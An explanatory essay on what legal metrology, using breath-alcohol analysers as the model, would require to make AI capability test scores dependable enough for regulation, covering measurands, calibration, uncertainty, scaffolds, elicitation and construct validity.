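# Measurement standards for AI capability tests: what legal metrology would require

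## Measurement, legal metrology and AI capability tests: the basic ideas

Legal metrology is the branch of measurement science that covers measurements the law relies on, such as the weight on a shop's scale, the litres on a petrol pump and the alcohol in a driver's breath. Customers pay by the reading on a shop's scale, so the law sets a tolerance for it, an authority approves the design and inspectors test individual scales. A kitchen scale gets no such checks because an error of 20 grams does little harm. AI developers and governments now test what AI models can do, for instance whether a model can break into a computer network. What would make a score on such a test as dependable as the reading on a shop's scale?

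Decisions already depend on test scores. In *Singapore Consensus*, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) set out research priorities in AI safety after a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. They point out that existing AI regulations and company commitments require developers to assess risks, that developers use those assessments to decide whether to release a model, and that the thresholds that trigger action are often expressed as test results.

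### The vocabulary of measurement

Metrologists have an agreed dictionary, the *International Vocabulary of Metrology* (VIM), published by the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. The third edition, JCGM (2012), defines metrology as the "science of measurement and its application". A fourth edition is being prepared. The minutes of JCGM's *28th Meeting* (2026) record a decision in January to put the final draft to a vote, and the draft text, ISO/IEC's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), gives the voting period as 21 April to 14 July. Five terms from the third edition matter most here.

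*Measurement* is the process of obtaining, by experiment, one or more values that one can reasonably attribute to a quantity. Putting apples on a scale and reading 1.2 kg is a measurement. According to JCGM's entry on *measurement*, the process presupposes a description of the quantity that suits the intended use of the result, a procedure, and a calibrated measuring system run according to that procedure. Under a note to the entry, one first decides how much uncertainty the intended use allows, then chooses a procedure and equipment that can stay within that limit. AI testers tend to build the test first and calculate an error bar afterwards, if at all.

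The *measurand* is the "quantity intended to be measured", according to JCGM's entry on the term. When a cook weighs out 300 grams of flour in a bowl, the measurand is the mass of the flour alone, even if the scale's display includes the bowl. In the entry's own example, a steel rod's length is specified at 20 °C, so someone who measures it at 23 °C has measured a slightly different quantity and must correct for the difference. *The 2012 International Vocabulary of Metrology*, an article on the vocabulary's third edition, explains that because the definition says "intended", analysts have to think clearly about what they are going to measure and state it at the start of any publication.

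JCGM defines *calibration* in two steps. The first establishes how an instrument's readings relate to known values, for example by placing a 1 kg reference weight on the kitchen scale and finding that it shows 1.02 kg. The second uses that relation to turn later readings into results, here by subtracting 20 grams from readings near a kilogram. Both the reference weight and the reading have an uncertainty, and a proper calibration states both.

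A measurement result has *traceability* (in full, "metrological traceability") if it can be related to a stated reference through an unbroken, documented chain of calibrations, each of which adds some uncertainty. An inspector checks the shop's scale with a test weight, a laboratory has compared that weight with a more accurate one, and the chain ends at the country's national metrology institute. *The role of national metrology institutes in artificial intelligence and machine learning*, from the British institute, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), explains that these institutes keep the national measurement standards. The US institute, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses the VIM's definition of traceability as its policy and recommends it to others. JCGM's entry on *metrological traceability* warns that a traceable result may still be too uncertain for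 its purpose or contain a mistake.

*Measurement uncertainty* describes the spread of values that one could reasonably attribute to the measurand, given what one knows. Suppose a bathroom scale shows 70.2, 69.8 and 70.1 kg in a row. The readings scatter, and if the scale stands on a thick carpet, they may also all be low, which repeating them will never reveal. JCGM's entry on *measurement uncertainty* includes both kinds of effect. A complete result is generally a value with its uncertainty. JCGM's entry on *measurement result* allows a bare number only where the uncertainty is negligible for the purpose.

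Some measurement uncertainty comes from not specifying exactly what is to be measured. The VIM calls this definitional uncertainty, and it causes AI testers a lot of trouble. For example, "the temperature of the room" could mean the temperature of the air by the radiator or by the window, which will differ, and no thermometer can settle which was meant. According to the VIM's introduction, definitional uncertainty sets a minimum for the total uncertainty.

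Metrologists themselves still disagree about these terms. One of the JCGM's working groups wanted the fourth edition to define uncertainty as the doubt about the measurand's value that remains after a measurement. At a webinar in July 2025, two thirds of about 450 respondents liked the idea, but half also said they needed more justification, and the draft put to the vote kept the old mathematical definition.

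### Scientific, industrial and legal metrology

COOMET's *Definition of Metrology*, from a regional association of metrology institutes, divides the field into three branches. Scientific metrology develops and maintains the references themselves, such as the best available realisation of the kilogram. Industrial metrology applies measurement in production, where a factory needs its gauges to agree so that the bolts fit the nuts. Legal metrology begins with a statute. The International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) described it, in OIML's *VIML* (2000), as the part of metrology that results from statutory requirements and concerns units, instruments and methods of measurement, with competent bodies to carry it out. (The current edition of that vocabulary is OIML's *International vocabulary of terms in legal metrology* (2022).)

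Scientific, industrial and legal metrology differ mostly in the consequences of error. A physicist with a bad reading publishes a correction, and a factory scraps a batch. A driver who loses a licence over a breath-alcohol reading can challenge the instrument, the operator and the calibration record in court, so the measurement has to withstand scrutiny from someone who wants to discredit it. AI capability testing developed as something like scientific and industrial metrology, with researchers comparing models and developers checking their own products. Legal thresholds would move it into legal metrology.

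### Two meanings of "standard"

JCGM's entry on *measurement standard* notes that the English word "standard" can mean either a specification or similar text (*norme* in French) or a reference for measurement (*étalon*). The first is a documentary standard, such as an ISO text that says how to test a product. The second is a measurement standard, which embodies a quantity with a stated value and uncertainty. The entry's examples include a 1 kg mass with a standard uncertainty of 3 micrograms, and a set of solutions of the hormone cortisol in human serum, each with a certified value.

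Much of the confusion about "AI standards" comes from treating written standards and measurement standards (étalons) as the same thing. A committee that announces a new AI standard has nearly always written a text. The text may usefully specify what laboratories should record, how many attempts they should run and how they should report the outcome. But if ten laboratories follow it exactly and get ten different scores for the same model, they cannot tell from the text which score is off, just as a grocer cannot tell from a manual on weighing that the scale reads high. For that they need an étalon, and for AI capabilities the closest candidate is probably a frozen reference model, one whose weights and running conditions never change.

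A popular benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) is not an étalon either. People often call benchmarks "standard" because they are widely used, but even a ruler that everyone uses has to be calibrated.

### How a capability test runs

As a typical example, suppose a laboratory wants to know how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. It prepares 100 tasks, each a small computer system with a planted flaw and a hidden string of text that the model can read only if it breaks in. A prompt specifies what the model should look for and what it may do. The model runs inside a scaffold, which is software that supplies prompts, tools and memory. The scaffold passes the model's commands to the target system, returns the output, and stops the run when the model has used up its allowed time or text.

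Models usually choose their words partly at random, so one attempt is weak evidence of what a model can do. The laboratory therefore runs each task ten times, and a grader marks each of the 1,000 attempts. Here the grader can be a short program that checks whether the hidden string appears in the answer. If the tasks asked for a laboratory protocol or an essay, the grader would be a human expert or a second AI model with a marking scheme, and the grader's mistakes would affect the score. Finally, a scoring rule reduces the 1,000 passes and failures to one number.

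The scoring rule can greatly change the reported result. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of solving each task on any attempt. Its average success rate is then 20%, but its chance of solving a given task at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Both figures correctly describe the same model, but they are values of different measurands. The first measures reliability, and the second measures how often an attacker willing to try ten times would succeed on a task. Under JCGM's entry on measured values, repeated readings can be averaged, which usually reduces the uncertainty, but taking the best of ten is a different operation.

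### Which part is the instrument?

In the VIM's terms, the model is the object being measured, like the apples on the scale. The tasks, prompts, grader and scoring rule make up the instrument, and the score is the indication, like the number on the scale's display. Under the VIM, measurement "implies comparison of quantities or counting of entities", so counting solved tasks could qualify as a measurement of something. The difficulty starts when someone infers "has this much hacking ability" from "solved 20% of these attempts", because a calibration would have to support that inference.

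Whether the scaffold is part of the object being measured or part of the instrument depends on the claim being tested. Song and colleagues distinguish an AI model from an AI system, which combines one or more models with other components such as interfaces and content filters. If the claim concerns the system that customers will use, and that system includes the scaffold, the scaffold is part of the object. If the claim concerns the model alone, the scaffold is part of the instrument, and a poor one will lower the score. The VIM gives a similar example of a battery whose voltage may drop because the voltmeter draws current from it. An electrician can calculate the undisturbed voltage from the internal resistances of the battery and the meter, but an evaluator has no accepted formula to correct for a poor scaffold. The usual remedy is elicitation, which means trying to get the best performance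 the model is capable of, and it's hard to know when that work is finished.

Applying the vocabulary to capability tests may stretch it beyond its intended use. The third edition assumes that measurement follows the same basic principles in physics, chemistry, laboratory medicine, biology and engineering. It doesn't list psychology, and a capability test looks much like an exam. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, argues for a mixture of metrology for things like hardware signals and methods closer to psychometrics (the measurement of mental traits through test items) for behaviour such as scheming. That seems right, but a court would still want to know how large the error could be, whichever tradition the method came from.

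### What the field says about its own tests

People who run and commission these tests criticise them fairly bluntly. *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a post by Keller, Steed and Bergman published by NIST's AI evaluation centre (CAISI at the time, CAISSI since autumn 2026), says that many evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone whether the measurements are valid. Its example is a claim about "mathematical reasoning" that rests on accuracy at answering maths problems. The post also says that some presentations of benchmark results leave out error bars, and that reports often lack the details a reader would need to judge them. In the terms above, these evaluations do not define the measurand, and often they do not state the uncertainty either.

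The *Singapore Consensus* reaches much the same conclusion in its section on metrology for AI risk assessment. It finds that current approaches generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. It adds that benchmarks and audits often have weak validity of three kinds: they may pick up test-taking quirks instead of ability, their results may not carry over to real use, and they may miss the abstract concept they are meant to measure, such as deception. Perrier is harsher and calls the field's practices largely incommensurable.

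These verdicts are expert judgements, and none of the three texts reports how many evaluations fail or by how much. They still carry some weight, because the contributors to the *Singapore Consensus* included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind (in a personal capacity) and people from several government AI institutes. Both groups have little reason to disparage their own tests.

The Singapore text also says that better metrology would reduce the need for large safety margins, a benefit developers might care about. Suppose a rule takes effect at a score of 50 and the uncertainty is 15 points either way. A cautious regulator would have to act at 35, which would catch some harmless models. If the uncertainty were 3 points, the same regulator could wait until 47.

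### What "regulatory-grade" means

A test result is *regulatory-grade* if a regulator could act on it and defend the decision on appeal. The second condition is harder to meet. Regulators can act on weak evidence, and sometimes they should, but on appeal a well-advised developer will ask what quantity the test measured, how far off the number could be, whether the tested model is the one on sale, and whether another laboratory would have got the same result. Using a well-known benchmark does not by itself answer these questions.

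Under the definition, a measurement does not always need to be very precise. A scale accurate only to the nearest 100 grams is useless for selling saffron, but it can prove that a sack sold as 10 kg holds only 5 kg. Similarly, a rough capability test might support a decision about a model far beyond a threshold, provided someone has established how rough the test is.

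## How legal metrology makes an instrument's result count in law

A breath-alcohol reading can convict a driver because several people checked the instrument, an evidential breath analyser, before the driver blew into it, and because rules limit how large its error may be. OIML publishes model rules for these instruments in Recommendation R 126, which member states should put into national law as far as they can. Part 1, *Evidential breath analysers* (2021), contains the requirements, and Part 2, under the same title (2021), contains the tests. Countries may adapt the text. Australia's National Measurement Institute adopted it with a list of deletions and additions in its own *Evidential breath analysers* (2025).

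R 126 does not cover screening devices, which give only a preliminary or pass/fail result or are too inaccurate to be conclusive. Courts do not convict drivers on the results of these devices. Many AI capability tests are probably at this level now, so their results can justify a closer look at a model but not a final judgement about it.

### The limit and the quantity behind it

A legal limit needs a quantity that an instrument can measure. A guide from the UK government (2013) gives two limits for Great Britain at that date, 9 and 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 ml of breath. The higher limit is 0.35 mg per litre in the unit that R 126 uses. Legislators judged what concentration makes a driver dangerous when they chose the limit, so the analyser only has to measure the concentration. An AI law that applied when a model "could seriously help an attacker" would leave whoever ran the test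 to decide which results count as serious help.

R 126 specifies the quantity to be measured narrowly. The analyser has to measure breath from the end of an exhalation, which is close to the air deep in the lungs. If the driver blows less than 1.2 litres, or for less than three seconds, the instrument must show an error message.

The instrument must also detect alcohol left in the mouth by a recent drink or mouthwash. One accepted method takes two breaths at least two minutes apart. If both readings, β₁ and β₂, reach the legal limit, the instrument calculates R = (1 − β₂/β₁)/t, where t is the time between them in minutes, and cancels the test if R is 0.03 or more. Readings of 0.30 and 0.28 mg/L two minutes apart give an R of 0.033, so the driver has no valid result, even though both readings were over a limit of 0.25 mg/L.

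### Approving the design

A manufacturer first submits the design for type approval. The Secretary of State grants approval in Britain, and the metrology institute METAS grants it in Switzerland under an ordinance of the justice department (DFJP). The testing laboratory needs at least one production sample, drawings, operating instructions and a description of the software.

To test accuracy, the laboratory needs a gas with a known alcohol concentration. Laboratories commonly make it by bubbling air through a mixture of water and alcohol at 34 °C, the temperature of breath. R 126 gives the concentration in the gas as β = 0.38866 × 10⁻³ × γ, where γ is the concentration in the liquid. A liquid with about 1.03 grams of alcohol per litre therefore produces gas at 0.40 mg/L. The uncertainty in the gas concentration may be no more than a third of the error allowed for the analyser.

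That allowance is the maximum permissible error. For a new instrument it is 0.020 mg/L or 5% of the true value, whichever is greater, so on gas at 0.40 mg/L the analyser must read between 0.38 and 0.42 mg/L. The standard deviation of repeated readings may not exceed a third of the allowance. The laboratory also runs a portable model at −10 °C and 45 °C, drops it from one metre, exposes it to radio waves and feeds it acetone to see how far each one moves the reading.

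### Checking and sealing each instrument

Type approval covers a design, so an individual analyser can still leave the factory badly adjusted. At initial verification, an inspector compares the analyser with the approved type, then tests it with gas whose value is traceable to a measurement standard. R 126 recommends at least three concentrations, with three readings at each. Every reading must fall within the permissible error, not just the average.

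National authorities decide who does this work. In France, the economics ministry designated the national testing laboratory, LNE, in its *Décision n° 08.00.110.008.1* (2008). The industry ministry extended the designation in its *Décision n° 12.00.831.001.1* (2012), which cites an accreditation from COFRAC, the French accreditation committee that checks bodies such as LNE.

An analyser that passes receives a mark and, where the rules require them, seals. Nobody can adjust a sealed analyser without breaking a seal.

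R 126 allows a wider error for analysers in service, 0.030 mg/L or 7.5%, because instruments age. It also limits drift to 0.020 mg/L over six months at a concentration of 0.40 mg/L. National authorities decide how often an analyser must be re-verified. The French government's order on breath analysers (2003) requires a sticker that is visible at the same time as the reading. It allows errors in service of 0.032 mg/L for concentrations below 0.400 mg/L and 8% for those from 0.400 to 2.000 mg/L.

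The French government's (2001) general order on measuring instruments forbids anyone to exploit the permissible errors to build in a systematic bias. For example, a petrol pump that always gave 0.4% too little would break this rule even if the tolerance were 0.5%.

### Notified bodies and market surveillance

The European Union's *Directive 2014/32/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), usually known as the Measuring Instruments Directive, sets common rules for ten categories of instrument, from water meters to exhaust gas analysers. Breath analysers are not on the list, so they remain a matter for national law. The amending *Directive (EU) 2026/706* (2026) concerns electric-vehicle chargers, compressed-gas dispensers and utility meters.

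For instruments on the list, the manufacturer must show that the product conforms. Some of the procedures for doing so require a notified body, an assessment organisation that a member state has vetted and reported to the European Commission. Market surveillance authorities look for bad instruments already on sale. Manufacturers must keep the technical file for ten years, show it to the authorities on request, and withdraw or recall products where necessary. A distributor who modifies an instrument in a way that could affect compliance takes on the manufacturer's duties. In AI testing, the counterpart to this distributor might be a testing company that rewrites the scaffold of an approved test.

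### How the permissible error reaches the courtroom

French judges used to be free to apply the permissible error or ignore it, according to a ministerial answer published by the Assemblée nationale, and courts reached different verdicts on the same reading. The Cour de cassation, the country's highest court for criminal cases, then required judges to apply it. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Mesure de l'alcool au volant* gives the margin as 0.03 mg/L for the lesser drink-driving offence and 8% for the more serious one. The lesser offence, with a limit of 0.25 mg/L, therefore begins at a reading of 0.28. The serious offence, with a limit of 0.40, begins at 0.44, because subtracting 8% from 0.44 leaves 0.405, while subtracting it from 0.43 leaves only 0.396. The order's own figure for the lesser offence is 0.032, which would reduce 0.28 to 0.248, just under the limit, so the rounding affects whether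 that reading counts as an offence.

Metrologists call such a margin a guard band. The earlier checks are supposed to keep every analyser in service within a known error, so the court subtracts that error and doesn't have to work out how accurate a particular analyser was on a given night. AI evaluators have no comparable figure to give a judge.

R 126 also favours the driver in smaller ways. The display cuts off the third decimal, so 0.427 becomes 0.42, and a country may require two breath samples and report the lower reading. The best-of-ten scoring described earlier has the opposite effect. That may be right if the test is meant to show what a determined attacker could achieve, but for breath tests the law fixes the rule in advance.

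### Software

Modern analysers run on software, and a small change to the code can shift every reading. R 126 takes its software requirements from OIML D 31, a general document on software-controlled instruments. It treats all of the analyser's software as "legally relevant", or subject to legal control. The software must carry a version number and a checksum or hash, a short string that is calculated from the files and will almost certainly change if anyone alters them. The type approval certificate records this identification, so an inspector can compare it with what the instrument displays. The analyser must also check its software at start-up and stop measuring if it detects a change.

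Installing software on the analyser requires breaking its seal. Reinstalling the same version counts as a repair, and installing a newer approved version counts as a modification. In both cases, the analyser cannot be used for legal purposes until an inspector has verified it and renewed the seal.

WELMEC, the European cooperation body for legal metrology, publishes more detailed advice in its Guide 7.2. Thiel (2025), of the German metrology institute PTB, describes two of the guide's extensions in *The European Artificial Intelligence Act and Legal Metrology*. Extension D gives a procedure for software updates, which the Measuring Instruments Directive doesn't regulate. Extension S explains how to separate the code that produces the measurement from the rest of the software, with defined channels between them. A manufacturer who has done this can update the rest without a new verification.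 Thiel also reports that, under the general EU test, an update requires recertification if it changes the product's function or performance in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, or if it raises the risk.

Capability tests could easily copy this part of the regime. A test's tasks, prompts, scaffold, grading program and scoring rule are files, so a laboratory can hash them in seconds. All of them would be legally relevant because they can change the score, but the web page that displays the results would not. A model that runs on a company's servers is harder to identify this way, because the laboratory cannot hash files it doesn't hold and the company may change them without notice.

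### The same steps for a capability test

The table sets each step beside a possible counterpart in AI testing. No authority has the powers in the last column today.

| Step | Breath analyser | Capability test | Who would do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal limit | Alcohol per litre of breath | A value of a defined measurand | Legislature or regulator |
| Type approval | A sample of the design | The test design: tasks, prompts, scaffold, grader, scoring rule, limits on time and attempts | A national authority, perhaps a metrology institute or government AI institute |
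| Maximum permissible error | 0.020 mg/L or 5% when new, 0.030 mg/L or 7.5% in service | Largest allowed departure from the established score of a frozen reference model | The approving authority |
| Initial verification | Each analyser, with traceable test gas | Each laboratory's installation of the test, with frozen reference models | An accredited body independent of the developer |
| Sealing | Physical seals and a software hash | Hashes of the test files, locked storage for the questions | The verifying body |
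| Re-approval after a change | Approval of the new software, then fresh verification and a new seal | Approval of new tasks, a new scaffold or a new grader, then fresh verification | The approving authority, then the verifying body |
| Periodic re-verification | Repeat tests at an interval set nationally | Repeat runs on the reference models and a search for leaked questions | The verifying body |
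| Market surveillance | Checks on instruments on sale, recalls | Spot checks on tests in use and on the scores developers report | The regulator |
| Margin before enforcement | In France, 0.03 mg/L or 8% | An allowance above or below the threshold | Regulator and courts |

Type approval and initial verification would divide the work differently for AI capability tests than for breath analysers. Copies of a test suite are identical, unlike analysers from one production line, which differ slightly. But the installation varies, for example in how much computing time a laboratory allows or which version of the grader it runs, and an inspector would spend most of a visit checking it.

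### Where the analogy fails

When a driver blows into a breath analyser, traffic law regulates the driver and metrology law regulates the instrument. British law joins the two, because the Acts that create the drink-driving offences also require an instrument of an approved type.

AI law so far regulates the companies whose models are tested, but not the tests. Under the EU's AI Act, as Thiel summarises it, companies that provide general-purpose models with systemic risk must evaluate them and manage the risks. No authority approves the evaluation. The term "conformity assessment" can hide this gap, because both the AI Act and the Measuring Instruments Directive, which belong to the same family of product laws, require it for certain products. The directive's assessor examines the measuring instrument, whereas the AI Act's assessor examines the AI system, which is what a capability test measures.

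Breath analysers and AI capability tests also differ in independence. An outside authority approves the design of a breath analyser, and neither the authority nor the maker gains anything from a particular driver's reading. An AI developer that designs a test, runs it on its own model and decides when elicitation is finished combines the roles of manufacturer, police officer and driver. The French rule against exploiting tolerances would matter a good deal here, since a developer could stay within every permitted error and still pick the lowest-scoring scaffold each time.

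OIML prints the whole test procedure for breath analysers, down to the gas concentrations, without harm because publication doesn't change the alcohol being measured. A capability test, however, loses much of its value once developers can train on the questions. An authority would therefore have to approve it partly in confidence, and a developer appealing against a result would be challenging an instrument that it could not fully inspect. Courts have ways of handling confidential evidence, but the need for confidentiality would still be a disadvantage compared with breath testing.

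The regime is also slow. Nine years separate the 2012 and 2021 editions of R 126. Zeuner and Couvreur (2025) complain in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* that AI product cycles last a fraction of the time it takes to write a standard. Models can exceed the range of a capability test before anyone has approved the test. R 126 requires an analyser to show when a sample exceeds its upper limit, for example by displaying "result > 2 mg/L". A benchmark on which every new model scores close to 100% ought to carry a similar warning.

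An authority with enough money and legal power could work around most of these differences. The lack of an equivalent to the test gas is a more serious problem. Hashes, seals and inspections can guarantee that a laboratory runs the same test as last year, but sealing an analyser that nobody had ever tried on a known gas would only preserve its error. The table substitutes frozen reference models for the gas, but they can serve that purpose only if someone first establishes what their scores mean.

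### AI inside the instrument

Metrologists have written about AI, but mostly about whether an instrument such as an electricity meter may contain a neural network. Thiel explains how the rules treat a network that keeps learning in use. Settings specific to one device, such as its calibration adjustment, may change without new certification as long as the instrument records the change. Changing settings common to every unit of the type requires an approved update. The 2023 edition of D 31 adds the "dynamic module", which is legally relevant software whose behaviour depends on settings that change over time, and the "snapshot", a static record of that module at one moment, which can include the network's structure and weights.

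Zeuner and Couvreur, of METAS, are less comfortable with AI in instruments. They argue that AI applications, unlike other purchased products, are prone to change their behaviour just after they go into service, and that someone must check for the equivalent of drift. Their scheme, still under development in 2025, has 15 testing steps, from an application's design to its disposal. Thiel reports that self-adapting measuring systems do not yet exist and that the AI modules in use were fully trained at the design stage. On that evidence, this drift is mostly a future problem for measuring instruments, since a network with fixed weights doesn't change by itself.

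In all of this work the thing measured is still electricity, water or alcohol. If a breath analyser contained a neural network, an inspector could feed it gas at 0.40 mg/L and check whether it read 0.40, without understanding the network. When the AI model itself is being measured, the inspector has no such known value to compare the result with. Thiel reads Article 15(2) and recital 74 of the AI Act as encouraging the Commission to work with international partners on metrology and measurement indicators for AI. He suggests that the Commission, WELMEC and OIML may take first steps together.

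The literature on AI inside instruments applies directly to one part of a capability test, the grader, when an AI model marks the answers. A laboratory could keep a snapshot of the grader, and an authority could treat replacing it as a modification that needs approval. An inspector could also test the grader on answers that human experts had already marked. The experts will disagree about some of those answers, which would limit how accurate anyone could show the grader to be.

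## Defining what a capability test measures

A breath analyser measures the alcohol in a litre of air from the end of an exhalation. Nobody has defined as plainly what an AI capability test measures. Suppose a model solves 62 of 100 hacking tasks. The 62% could describe only those 100 tasks, estimate how the model would do on thousands of similar tasks, or indicate a general hacking ability that would show up on other tests too. These are different measurands, and a regulator could draw different conclusions from each.

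*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) distinguishes defining a measurand from realising it in practice. Building a benchmark is part of realising the measurand.

### Three candidate measurands

The narrowest definition of what a capability test measures is the score on a particular benchmark under particular conditions. From a score of 62%, a regulator can conclude that the model solved 62% of these tasks, but nothing about any other task. Even this definition requires more than the benchmark's name. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) lists what testers should specify about the system, including its version, any fine-tuning, its settings and tools, and how much text or how many queries it may use. When people grade the answers, *Quantifying Reproducibility in NLP and ML*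 (2021) adds the definition of the quality they are judging and the method for combining their verdicts.

A more useful measurand would be performance over a wider population of similar tasks. The regulator could then conclude that the model would exploit about 62% of a certain class of flaws in web servers, for example, including flaws that no tester has tried. As in an opinion poll, this conclusion requires someone to define the population and draw a fair sample from it. NIST has separate estimators for accuracy on a benchmark and for "generalized" accuracy over the wider population.

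*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences and found that only about 17% used any random sampling, while 12% relied entirely on whatever data was easy to get. One of its examples is AIME, a mathematics exam that students sit without calculators. The questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. In hacking tests, even a random sample of servers can mislead, because attackers choose their targets. If they can find the weakest servers, the average over all servers understates the danger.

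The most ambitious candidate is a latent ability, a hidden trait that explains scores on many tests. Psychometricians estimate such traits with item response theory, which in its common form gives the chance of solving a task as 1/(1 + e^−(aθ − b)), where θ is the ability, b is the task's difficulty and a is how strongly success depends on the ability. With a = 1, a model of ability 1 solves a task of difficulty 0 about 73% of the time and one of difficulty 3 about 12% of the time. If the formula fits, a regulator can predict a model's results on unseen tasks whose difficulty is known, and can compare two models that took different tests.

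All of this assumes that the abilities in the formula exist and that the analyst has picked the right ones. Perrier doubts that a single scale of capability must exist. One model may be better at breaking into web applications and another at taking apart compiled programs, in which case they can't be ranked by overall capability.

The choice of capability theory also changes a test's results. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, gave seven open models eight sets of questions in several wordings, then analysed the same answers under four theories. Average accuracy and item response theory mostly ranked the models alike. But for one model that was equally accurate on two of the sets, item response theory estimated a lower ability on one of them because that set's questions were easier.

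Under the other two theories, Jo and Wilson estimated separate skills, such as social reasoning. In one of these analyses they treated world knowledge as a separate skill, and the estimates for social reasoning came out markedly higher because they could attribute some of the wrong answers to missing knowledge. Whether an AI system meets a legal threshold for social reasoning could therefore depend on the diagram of skills that the analyst drew beforehand. Jo and Wilson don't claim that any of the four theories is correct. They want evaluators to publish an "Evaluation Card" that states which theory they assumed and why.

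### Quantities defined by their procedure

Metrologists already work with many quantities that are defined only by the procedure used to measure them. One example is the Rockwell C hardness of steel. A machine presses a diamond cone into the steel with a light force, then a heavy one, then the light one again, and measures how much deeper the cone has gone. The hardness is 100 minus that depth in units of 0.002 mm, so an extra 0.08 mm gives a hardness of 60. *Rockwell Hardness HRC Scale Definition*, from the International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM), sets the angle of the cone at 120°, the radius of its tip at 200 micrometres, the heavy force at 1,470.9975 newtons for 5 seconds and the temperature at 23 °C. The heavy force equals 150 kilograms-force, a value chosen by convention and kept when the units changed to newtons.

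Low, Gettings and colleagues state in *Rockwell Hardness* that this hardness is not a fundamental property of a material and that there is no independent way to measure it. Manufacturers still accept or reject metal based on it. Octane number also depends on how it is measured. A standard engine compares a fuel's tendency to knock with that of reference blends, but there are two standard procedures with different engine conditions, so the same petrol has two octane numbers, both valid.

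An operationally defined measurand is defined by reference to a documented and widely accepted procedure, and only results from that same procedure are comparable (ISO 17034, cited by the international committee for metrology in chemistry and biology, CCQM 2019). The law can set that procedure, as it does for the moisture content of grain. Countries dry grain in different ways and get quite different results, so national authorities fix a reference method, and the same wheat can have different legal moisture contents in different countries.

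CCQM accepts a quantity of this kind into its international database only if the method is internationally agreed and gives a stable reference point over time. The quantity must also fall within the committee's field and, as a national institute applies it, stand at the top of a chain of calibrations. Today's capability tests would fail on at least agreement and stability. Grain moisture also fails the criteria, as does the alcohol content of wet air calculated with Dubowski's formula, which R 126 uses for its test gas. Evidently, a quantity can be used to decide legal questions without meeting the committee's criteria.

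When a method does not directly measure the stated quantity, CCQM recommends defining the quantity more narrowly. For example, the Kjeldahl method for protein in food measures nitrogen and multiplies the result by an agreed factor, so the committee suggests defining the quantity as the amount of nitrogen. A regulator could likewise define "hacking ability" as the share of specified tasks solved under specified conditions.

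### Elicitation inside the definition

Defining capability by procedure would make a court's task much easier, because the judge could ask whether the laboratory had followed the procedure without having to decide what reasoning is. It would also remove much of the definitional uncertainty. *On the Measurand Definition* (Mari, 2006) discusses the "diameter" of a hole that isn't perfectly round. A procedure can define that diameter by specifying where to place the gauge.

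Anyone who knows how a test works can also optimize for the test instead of the quantity it is meant to measure. In 2008 investigators found that suppliers in China had added melamine, a nitrogen-rich industrial chemical, to watered-down milk so that it would pass protein tests, which measured nitrogen. The nitrogen readings were correct, but they overstated the protein content, and the milk made children ill. A developer that trains a model on tasks resembling those in the official test does something similar, perhaps unintentionally.

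The greater drawback is that the scaffold and the elicitation effort become part of the definition. BIPM can specify "5 seconds", but nobody has a comparable rule for when to stop elicitation. Keller and colleagues list as an open question how an evaluation can distinguish best-case performance from average reliability.

An authority could prescribe one scaffold for every model. Laboratories could repeat the test easily, but the result would favour models that happen to suit the scaffold and would be weak evidence of what an attacker could do with a better one. Alternatively, the authority could prescribe a budget, such as two engineers for ten days with a fixed amount of computing, and let the engineers tune the scaffold to each model. That is closer to what attackers do, but the score depends partly on the engineers.

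Under either rule, someone will later publish a better scaffold. If the authority keeps the old one, the official score becomes a less accurate measure of the real danger. If it adopts the new one, it has changed the measurand, and last year's scores are no longer comparable with new ones. Breath testing doesn't have this problem because people don't develop better ways to exhale.

A procedure-defined score still seems the best candidate for a legal trigger, because it is the only one that a laboratory could defend line by line on appeal. But it is useful only if somebody checks, separately and repeatedly, that the score rises when the danger does.

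### Construct validity

Such a check should establish what social scientists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the concept it claims to measure. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that evaluating generative AI is a social-science measurement problem because the concepts being measured are abstract and contested, like "democracy" and "ideology". They distinguish four levels. The background concept is everything people might mean by a word, and the systematized concept is an explicit definition that ties it to things one can observe. The instruments are the third level, and the measurements themselves are the fourth.

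For a hacking test, the background concept might be "could seriously help an attacker", and the systematized version might be "lets a person without security training take control of an unpatched company server within a day". Researchers would build tasks and write a grading program only after defining the systematized version. Wallach and colleagues complain that machine-learning researchers often skip that definition and go straight from the vague idea to the instrument. For example, different mathematics benchmarks start from different ideas of mathematical reasoning, and some scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which ought to be irrelevant.

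Writing the definition down first also lets people who can't read the code, such as most legislators, argue about it.

Wallach and colleagues also answer the objection that existing evaluations "kind of work" and everyone uses them, replying that this is no longer enough now that the systems are in wide use. They mostly assert this, and Bean and colleagues' review of benchmarks offers better evidence. In that review, 78% of the articles defined what they were testing, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review covers academic benchmarks up to 2024, not the tests that governments run for dangerous capabilities. Two reviewers reading the same article agreed only moderately, so the percentages are rough, but the gap they describe is large.

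In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) collected the scores of 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Two benchmarks that both measure reasoning should rank the models in a similar order (convergent validity) and agree with each other more than with a benchmark for something else, such as knowledge (discriminant validity). But the reasoning benchmarks agreed with the knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed among themselves.

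In a subset of the tests, sharing an answer and scoring format predicted agreement between tests about twice as strongly as sharing a concept. The effect of a shared concept vanished when the researchers compared tests graded by an AI model only with the other tests. The accuracy score on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, tracked reasoning benchmarks more closely than it tracked other bias benchmarks.

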